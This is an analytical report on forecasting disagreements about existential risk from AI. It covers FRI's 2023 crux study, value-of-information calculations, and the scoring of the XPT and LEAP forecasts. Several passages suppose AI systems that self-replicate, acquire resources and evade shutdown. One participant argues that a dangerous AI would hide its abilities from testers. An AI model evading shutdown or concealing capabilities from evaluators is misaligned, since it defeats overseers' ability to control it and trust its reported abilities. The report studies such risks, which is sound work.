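FRI's last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, which would affect their judgment of AI and of much else. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, skeptics tend to list the steps that must all happen before humanity dies out: someone builds a superintelligent AI, it acquires dangerous goals, people fail to stop it, and it kills everyone. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

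Teshi and many others in the concerned group list four steps that must all happen for humanity to survive. Researchers have to learn how to control advanced AI, developers have to be careful enough to use what they learn, countries have to coordinate, and nobody can later build an unsafe system. If each step has a 50% chance, humanity has about a 6% chance of surviving and a 94% chance of going extinct.

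The multiplication is correct in both cases, but neither list covers every route to its outcome. Humanity might die out without going through one of the skeptics' steps, or survive even if one of the concerned group's steps fails, so each result is only a minimum. With these numbers, extinction and survival each have at least a 6% chance, and the extinction risk could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. The participants' estimates depended heavily on which outcome they treated as the default, and multiplying the steps doesn't show which default is right.

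Three skeptics named the long chain of steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group. They took survival as the default because the world usually changes slowly and many predicted disasters never came. Blake mentioned the population bomb, the panic over Halley's Comet, and the Y2K bug. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, often without meaning to. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would end a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

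Rosenberg and colleagues add that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. They base this on what participants wrote and said, and didn't test whether the same people reason that way about other subjects. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that if concerned people accept long theoretical arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the position being defended, since someone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it ever has. The first reader agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned group's case, saying that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

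Wesley, a concerned participant, denied that the argument was long. He argued that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, that they are making progress, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. This version is short, but a skeptic could reply that each clause hides several of the steps they had been arguing about.

### What was left to disagree about

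Accurate summaries make ignorance a less likely explanation for the disagreement, but they don't rule out motivated belief. Someone whose career or identity depends on a high or low estimate could summarize the opposing case perfectly and still find reasons to reject it. Rosenberg and colleagues raise this possibility and cite research on motivated reasoning, but no part of the project was designed to measure it.

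They did narrow down the subject of the dispute. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. FRI had fixed the definitions, and moral premises don't seem to have mattered much either, because many skeptics found their own estimates alarming. Gus, one of the skeptics, called 1% a high risk, and Blake thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

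The two groups still disagreed about facts and causes, chiefly how soon AI would surpass people at everything, what goals it would have, and whether people would react in time. XPT readers could see only that the experts' estimate was higher. After the 2023 project, readers who think capable AI will quickly improve itself have a reason to start nearer the concerned group's estimate, and those who expect decades of slow adoption have a reason to start nearer the skeptics'. They don't have to trust the forecasters, but they still need evidence about these premises, and most of it won't arrive by 2030.

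## Pre-registered cruxes and how their worth is measured

Participants in FRI's 2023 project wrote down how they would react to possible future events. This record works like pre-registration in a joint experiment. It makes it harder for a skeptic to dismiss a finding they said would multiply their estimate by ten, or for a worried researcher to convincingly cite as cause for alarm a milestone they said would make no difference. But the record is only useful if the events bear on the larger risk, so FRI calculated how much knowing each outcome would be worth.

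### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff picked about 11 of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions, 33 in all. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI then wrote fuller definitions for four questions, and participants spent about an hour on each of those. One was about economic growth by 2070. The other three repeated ten-minute questions with the same or slightly different conditions, which lets readers see whether longer thought changed the answers.

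Participants had already given *u*, their overall chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. For each question they added *c*, the chance that the crux happens, and *u*₁, the chance of catastrophe if it does. FRI calculated *u*₀, the chance of catastrophe if the crux doesn't happen, from the other three figures, as in Karger's example:

*u*₀ = (*u* − *c* × *u*₁) / (1 − *c*)

The prompt didn't specify whether participants should consider only the event's direct effect or everything it would reveal about the world. A law requiring tests of AI models might make people safer, but a participant could still raise their risk estimate on learning it had passed, because governments might pass such a law only after a scare. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything the event would reveal. A higher *u*₁ therefore doesn't mean the participant thought the event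 itself would do harm.

### How much one answer is worth

FRI's first measure, the value of information (VOI), is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own estimate. FRI measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence of a new estimate *r* from an old estimate *p* is

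KL(*r*, *p*) = *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log[(1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)]

If *r* is right, this is how much a forecaster's log score improves on average when they report *r* instead of *p*. FRI's figures use base-10 logarithms. The VOI averages the divergence over the two possible answers:

VOI = *c* × KL(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × KL(*u*₀, *u*)

FRI gives the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did. Those cases account for 35% × 28%, or 9.8 of her 20 percentage points. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% of cases in which this doesn't happen, so her estimate there is 10.2/65, or 15.7%.

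The divergence is 0.00797 if the answer is yes and 0.00267 if it is no. Her VOI is therefore (0.35 × 0.00797) + (0.65 × 0.00267), or about 0.0045.

That number means little without a comparison, so FRI divides it by the VOI of a perfect crystal ball, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The maximum is

−*u* log *u* − (1 − *u*) log(1 − *u*)

For someone at 20%, it is 0.217, and Alice's question is worth 2.08% of that. The best questions resolving by 2030 that FRI found for the concerned group are worth a similar share.

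FRI says it chose a logarithmic measure partly because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is smaller for the first change (about 0.00017) than for the second (about 0.00146). The first is larger only when divergence is expressed as a percentage of each person's maximum, at about 5% against 0.8%. These percentages are therefore better than the raw scores for comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

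### Why a confident skeptic can't expect to move far

A person's overall probability has to equal the weighted average of their conditional probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't give more than a 10% chance to any finding that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already the whole 0.1%. For a finding that would raise it to 20%, the concerned group's final median, the limit is 0.5%.

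In Karger's example, which combines the skeptics' medians, a person at 0.1% gives a 1% chance to a finding that would raise their estimate to 1%. The question's VOI is about 0.00006, roughly a seventieth of Alice's. But the maximum VOI for someone at 0.1% is only 0.0034, so the question provides about 1.8% of the maximum, close to Alice's 2.08%.

A low raw VOI is therefore not evidence of stubbornness, because it follows from the skeptic's starting estimate. It would be just as low if the skeptic had reached 0.1% by wishful thinking. Rosenberg and colleagues picked out each person's most informative question. As a share of the maximum, the median VOI of these questions was 9.5% for skeptics and 5.3% for concerned participants.

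### How much an answer would narrow a dispute

A question can matter a great deal to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI's second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is how much the answer is expected to shrink or widen their disagreement. FRI measures the disagreement by adding the divergence of Alice's estimate from Bob's to the divergence of Bob's from Alice's. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, the sum simplifies to

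*D* = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*))]

The VOD is the current value of *D* minus its expected value once the question is answered. FRI calls a question convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if it is negative.

The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI combines their estimates into a single probability for weighting the two outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together.

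The strongest convergent question was about ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether it or a similar group would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. FRI works through the figures for Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, theirs had the median percentage change in disagreement.

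| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points | Divergence, *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance, or odds of 0.176, and Yael gave it 31.5%, or odds of 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285, which is a probability of 22.17%. The expected divergence is (22.17% × 0.696) + (77.83% × 0.401), or 0.466. That is about 5.3% below 0.493, which agrees with FRI's 5.35%, allowing for rounding in the published inputs.

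Rosenberg and colleagues also say that the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. According to the appendix that defines VOD, the 5.35% is a fall in divergence, which depends on the gap in log odds as well as the gap in points. FRI seems to have taken 5.35% off 22.7 as though divergence and the gap in points were interchangeable. Its figures for another pair follow the same pattern. FRI reports that a divergent question would widen their gap from 30 points to 33.1, which is 30 increased by 10.33%, the rise in divergence. Direct weighting gives 32.9. The error is small. With direct weighting, the best question in the project would narrow the middle pair's gap by about one point rather than 1.2.

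Even that point depends on the compromise probability. Weighting the outcomes by Yael's own 31.5% leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, while using Blake's 15% reduces it to 20.9. Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, and Blake's hardly moves either way, so she should expect them to be as far apart after the answer as before. The predicted convergence comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that the evaluators probably won't find anything.

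If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake barely reacts, and the gap between them grows to 30 points. The gap shrinks only if 2030 passes without such a finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried. Even so, one of the question's two versions was the most convergent question due by 2030 for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, on whether an AI would write and deploy better AI software unasked, came first for only seven.

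### What would move each group

The next table gives group medians for some of the questions. The last two columns show VOI as a share of the maximum.

| Question, due by 2030 unless stated | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptical | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows over 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
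| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment (giving AI the goals people intend) | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find AI able to replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone to exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
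| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Questions about whether respected people on a group's own side would change their minds topped both lists for 2030. Apart from these and the replication question, the two groups cared about different things. The concerned group wanted to know whether anyone would learn to control AI, while the skeptics, who thought killing everyone was very hard, wanted to know whether anything could do it. Evidence that settled one group's main doubts would therefore often not change the other group's view.

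Six questions had no value to the median member of either group, including some that people often argue about. One was whether AI would help push American growth to 4% a year. More than half of each group thought this had little to do with catastrophe, and several participants pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. The six also included whether AI would write academic reviews and successful phone apps by itself, and whether Democrats and Republicans would split over AI as they had over the environment.

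The wording of the questions may explain some of these results. Both groups thought it was important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. Yet a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero. One concerned participant thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and another did not know who would judge it.

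FRI also calculated how much each group expected the other to learn, by combining one group's probabilities for the crux with how much the other group said it would change its mind. On the replication question, this multiplied the skeptics' median VOI by about 120 and moved the question from eighth place to second. The concerned group expected the skeptics to learn much more from the answer than the skeptics themselves did. FRI suggests that the two sides could bet on questions like this.

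### Red flags and green flags

An event that would change someone's mind completely but probably won't happen has a low value of information (VOI). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) therefore listed such events separately, as red flags if they would raise the estimate of catastrophe and green flags if they would lower it.

For the skeptics, one red flag was a pair of AI disasters within three years. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days, and the second would have to be ten times as bad. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance and, if it happened, would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%, still far below the concerned group's 20%. The skeptics would also raise their estimate sharply if an AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative, to 1% according to a table in FRI's report or 1.5% according to the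 text.

The replication finding was another red flag, but it is unclear how much it would raise the skeptics' estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give 1% as the skeptics' median estimate after such a finding, the source of Karger's tenfold increase. In an appendix, they describe the median change as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. Individual figures vary widely. A skeptic called Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI "virus" could work undetected for decades. Blake, as the table shows, would go from 0.20% to 0.22%.

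The concerned group's clearest red flag was a war between major powers, which would raise its median estimate to 40%. Its green flags included an accepted theoretical solution to alignment, which would lower the median to 2%. The skeptics also gave that solution a 5% chance but wouldn't change their estimates if it came. This fits their low opinion of theoretical arguments, though the concerned side also chose the experts who would judge whether a solution had been found. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the skeptics' median would halve to 0.05% and the concerned group's would fall to 10%.

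### When the same news drives people apart

The growth question was worth more to the concerned group than any question due by 2030, but for the middle pair it would widen the disagreement by 5.34%. If growth were fast, ten participants across both groups would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates.

Two concerned participants show how this could happen, because the same economic boom would move their risk estimates in opposite directions. Vincent thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI had much in common, so he would put the risk at 60% if growth exceeded 15% in some year and at 13.9% if it never did. Stella would put it at 1% with such growth and 19.8% without it. She had noticed that the definition of growth excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would mean people had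 learned to control very capable systems.

The replication question divided the concerned group too. Five of them would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points after a positive finding, while Ume would cut theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a capable AI with hostile goals would be unlikely to reveal its abilities to testers, so an AI that did reveal them would probably be safe. Whether or not that argument is right, it means that not everyone in the concerned group would treat a finding of dangerous abilities as bad news.

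### How far to trust the answers

One result reversed when participants thought for an hour instead of ten minutes. In the short version of the question about two AI disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate to 37%, but in the long version they would have lowered it to 17%. Individual answers to the long version ranged from 6% to 90%, so few were close to the median.

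The results from the two versions of a question on American AI policy are almost as hard to reconcile. In the short version, participants estimated the chance that the government would adopt at least four of twelve proposals by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The median was 65% in the concerned group and 15% among the skeptics. In the long version the government had to adopt at least five, which is harder, yet the skeptics' median rose to 50% while the concerned group's fell to 36%. The short version was one of the most divergent questions in the project, at −7.1%, but the long version had almost no effect on disagreement. Thirty of the 33 short questions never had an hour-long version, so they can't be checked this way.

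Some answers contradicted each other. For example, a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't also give a crux a 10% chance and say the risk would be 5% if it came true, because those two figures imply a risk of at least 0.5%. FRI asked people to fix such answers. Out of 647 sets, it dropped six that stayed impossible and seven that implied a catastrophe was certain, or couldn't happen, if the crux didn't come true. FRI dropped few sets, but coherence is a weak test, because someone can give three figures that fit together without having thought hard about any of them.

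Each group had only 11 people, so many of the rankings also depended on who happened to take part. FRI checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the real participants, with repeats allowed. The concerned group's top questions mostly stayed at the top, but the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise after the first few questions.

The participants also argued about what would count as a yes. James, a skeptic, thought AI might pass the replication test "only barely". Evading shutdown could mean keeping spare copies on several rented servers, or the much harder task of breaking into well-guarded computers. People may also fill such gaps according to what they already believe. A worried forecaster might picture an AI that defies a government, while a skeptic might picture a laboratory stunt. The two could then give different conditional estimates even if they would react identically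 to the same event.

Eve and Blake also raised an objection that matters more for source bias. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to conclude that an AI had technically passed. Blake thought evaluators might get a positive result by pressuring a model into behavior it would never show unprompted. Under the rules, the evaluators would decide by their own standards what counted as effective, and an expert panel would step in only if several projects disagreed. A skeptic who distrusts the evaluators can therefore promise to update on their findings and later reject them as biased.

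It is also hard to hold people to their conditional estimates. If the crux never happens, nobody learns whether the person would have updated as promised. If it does happen, others can only compare the promised estimate with the new one, and they can't score either against the outcome until 2100. FRI noticed some inconsistency during the project. Concerned participants often said particular policies would barely affect their estimates, but a few cut theirs substantially that spring because politicians had started paying attention to AI.

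### Several answers at once

Dozens of these questions will resolve by 2030, and their answers will overlap in the information they provide. If two questions always resolved the same way, the second would add nothing once the first was known, however high its VOI. FRI didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of events, so adding up the individual percentages won't show how much of the disagreement will remain.

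In *Conditional Trees*, another FRI project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to produce simplified Bayesian networks of forecasting questions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events that shows which probabilities depend on which others, so it can represent the overlap that the 2023 collaboration left out. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The 2023 collaboration took some of its candidate cruxes from this project.

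The final question, whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, was narrower than the one in the collaboration. FRI picked the four most informative nearer-term questions and put them on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Visitors can forecast each question alone and also give conditional forecasts that link it to the final one. The organizers have less control over who takes part because they no longer recruit two camps by hand. There is still selection, though, because people who choose to forecast human extinction are an unusual group.

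### Progress in AI and its effects

Many of the weak cruxes were about future AI capabilities, such as writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such milestones do so little to settle disagreements. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030 and gave each a probability. They then forecast the American economy under each one, and also gave overall forecasts.

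In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their forecasts for the economy could differ because they assigned different probabilities to the scenarios, or because they expected different economic effects from the same AI progress.

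Karger and colleagues separated the two causes with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts into parts by source. They found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less came from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. This contradicted the view they set out to test, that people broadly agree on the economics and disagree mainly about AI's progress.

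The economists' median forecast for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 was about 59% in the slow scenario and 55% in the rapid one, a difference of four points. Within the rapid scenario, their combined forecast ran from about 45% at the 10th percentile to 65% at the 90th. Part of that 20-point range is each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them, but a reader who knew for certain that AI would advance rapidly would still have learned surprisingly little about jobs.

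FRI's two groups had the same kind of dispute in 2023, when both expected powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow. The economists forecast growth and employment, so their results can't show that disputes about extinction divide up in the same proportions, but they make it less surprising that technical milestones were poor cruxes. Evidence about what happens after capable systems come into use is more likely to narrow either dispute, though it is harder to get than a test score.

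### The cruxes in late 2026

For the mathematics question, participants forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be "responsible for" solving at least one of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI would count as responsible if people had identified the key pieces of the solution by prompting it. In November 2026, about three years before the deadline, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem. The rules leave the formal verdict to a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers, but the event that participants had in mind has happened.

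Neither group had expected one of the most striking advances since the project. The skeptics had given it a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the group that was less worried about AI came slightly closer. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single question to which people gave ten minutes' thought.

The participants had also forecast that a solution would barely change their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so if anything they would have found a solution mildly reassuring. A concerned participant who now cites the proof as a reason for alarm, or a skeptic who now cites it as a reason to take the danger seriously, is departing from those forecasts. They may have good reasons, since the proof arrived along with many other advances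 that the question didn't cover. But because their forecasts were written down, they owe an explanation of what they missed in 2023.

The answer to the question about American growth looks likely to be no. Growth averaged 2.4% a year over the five years to 2025, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected about 2.5% a year for 2025 to 2029. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most tasks, they expected only 3.3%. FRI set its threshold at 4%, so a negative answer will be weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

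Most of the other questions can resolve before the deadline only if the answer is yes, and several depend on polls or expert panels planned for 2030. The replication question stays open until the end of 2030 unless evaluators report all three abilities first. Such a report would leave Blake and Yael further apart than they were in 2023, so the narrowing that FRI calculated for them can't happen before 2031.

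## What happened when the forecasts could be checked

Few of the 2023 cruxes have resolved, but the XPT included questions with earlier deadlines. In September 2025, FRI scored the forecasts for 38 of the 172 questions, those with known outcomes by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. Participants had last revised their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

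The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

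Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but FRI found no evidence that even the median beat the trend formula.

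### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
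| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four, but the results were not independent. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so a forecaster who missed it would have been wrong four times. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios in the last column, which treats the results as independent, would give that person odds of about 65 to one in favor of the experts. Treating the four results as a single observation would give odds of only about three to one. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably much closer to three.

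Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

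The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Selection could produce this pattern even if no group knew more than the others. People tend to enter a field because they expect it to matter, and superforecasters have learned from hundreds of short-range questions that most things change slowly. If so, the AI experts were as optimistic about technology as the climate experts and happened to work in the field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate. They may also have understood language models better. A handful of results can't distinguish these explanations.

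### Whose estimate for 2100 gains from this

FRI had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates deserve trust. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. More accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

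This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and luck hides real correlations:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero with about a hundred people. Overlapping questions make the problem worse, because one surprise about language models changes several scores at once.

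The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, which gives them reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did in 2022, but doesn't show that they were also wrong about extinction. Most of the dispute was about what happens after advanced AI arrives, and the superforecasters remained much less worried than the experts even when FRI asked them to assume its arrival. The experts also gave the Olympiad result less than a one-in-ten chance, so the people who were more worried about extinction had not foreseen the pace of progress either.

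The experts and superforecasters tied on accuracy overall, but that result is an average across very different subjects. On AI, the experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. Years of specialist study didn't make the experts more accurate overall than well-read generalists, which a skeptic could take as a reason to give their alarm no extra weight. But the tie also weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters, who are supposed to be credible because of their accuracy.

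Even a clear winner on the 38 questions would not have settled much about 2100, because all the forecasts covered the same three years and none tested what AI systems do once they can outperform people at most work, or how governments respond. More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

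### Other scorecards

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also judges his own forecasts too slow.

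If Todd is right, some of the people with the most to gain from optimism about AI also made some of the most accurate forecasts. They may have done so because they could see models the public couldn't. Financial interest and inside knowledge often come together, so a listener who discounts forecasts from people with a financial interest also loses some inside knowledge. Alternatively, company leaders may always predict fast progress and have looked accurate only because progress was fast in this period.

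Forecasters can also make mistakes when they try to account for someone else's interests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts overestimated how reluctant AI companies would be to report high scores, reasoning that a model that is good at hacking would bring the companies more scrutiny.

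Some of the most worried forecasters, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has AI taking over the work of improving AI and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their group had predicted. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own group's work, but published results unfavorable to it.

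### A panel that answers every month

The XPT's organizers asked most questions once and then had to wait years for answers. FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has collected forecasts roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Each survey is called a wave, and the median expert spent 44 minutes per wave in the first three.

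For LEAP, FRI chose people policymakers would be likely to consult, whereas in 2023 it had picked participants for their views on catastrophe. This makes selection less of a problem, though Open Philanthropy, which helped find the concerned participants for the 2023 project, is one of LEAP's two funders. Arvind Narayanan, who would rather discard probabilities of extinction, is one of the coauthors. Most LEAP questions are about things he could accept as measurable, such as the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. The median expert expected that share to reach 18% by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

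Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 51% of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. If AI does so, the median forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16, the optimistic quarter's forecasts will score less than 0.04, and the pessimistic quarter's will score more than 0.49.

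One forecast failed within weeks. In its fourth survey wave, which closed on December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the best score an AI model would reach on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, according to a note under the post. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no earlier model had solved. The experts were still about five years off, but each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points.

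FRI wants to find the panelists who do best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. The same method showed no pattern in the XPT, but LEAP will have far more questions.

### Arguments over wording

A forecasting question with a clear answer may not measure what people wanted to know. In wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

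FRI resolves other questions by asking the panel itself. It will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. As with reciprocal scoring, panelists are forecasting what their colleagues will say, and a leaning they all share can affect both the forecast and the resolution.

FRI also misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked experts what share of the panel would choose each one to describe the state of AI in 2030. Its summary said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that FRI hadn't asked for probabilities, and that someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. FRI accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its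 report.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, made a similar complaint about the fifth wave. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, and had asked when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a blog post, FRI called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

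Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full report supports a different conclusion. Many who expected AI to pass the mark early also thought that doing so wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters had answered only one set of questions, in 2024, so FRI had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering new ones. Many questions were about weather, sports and finance, where quick access to data helps. With new systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass the mark by luck.

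The objection is partly fair. FRI did say in its post that people debated the significance of the milestone, but it left out their reasons, and "bullish" suggests an enthusiasm that many of the forecasters didn't feel. But Good Judgment has an obvious interest in claiming that machines can't yet replace its forecasters, and part of its evidence is now out of date. It noted that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on questions taken from prediction markets. By July 2026 an AI system ranked above them on those questions, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were by then statistically level with superforecasters overall, though FRI acknowledged that its comparison still depended on the 2024 answers.

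A contest with current human forecasts gave much the same result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. The median superforecaster's date of 2028 now looks too late, if anything, and the experts and the public gave even later dates.

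### What a year of news changed

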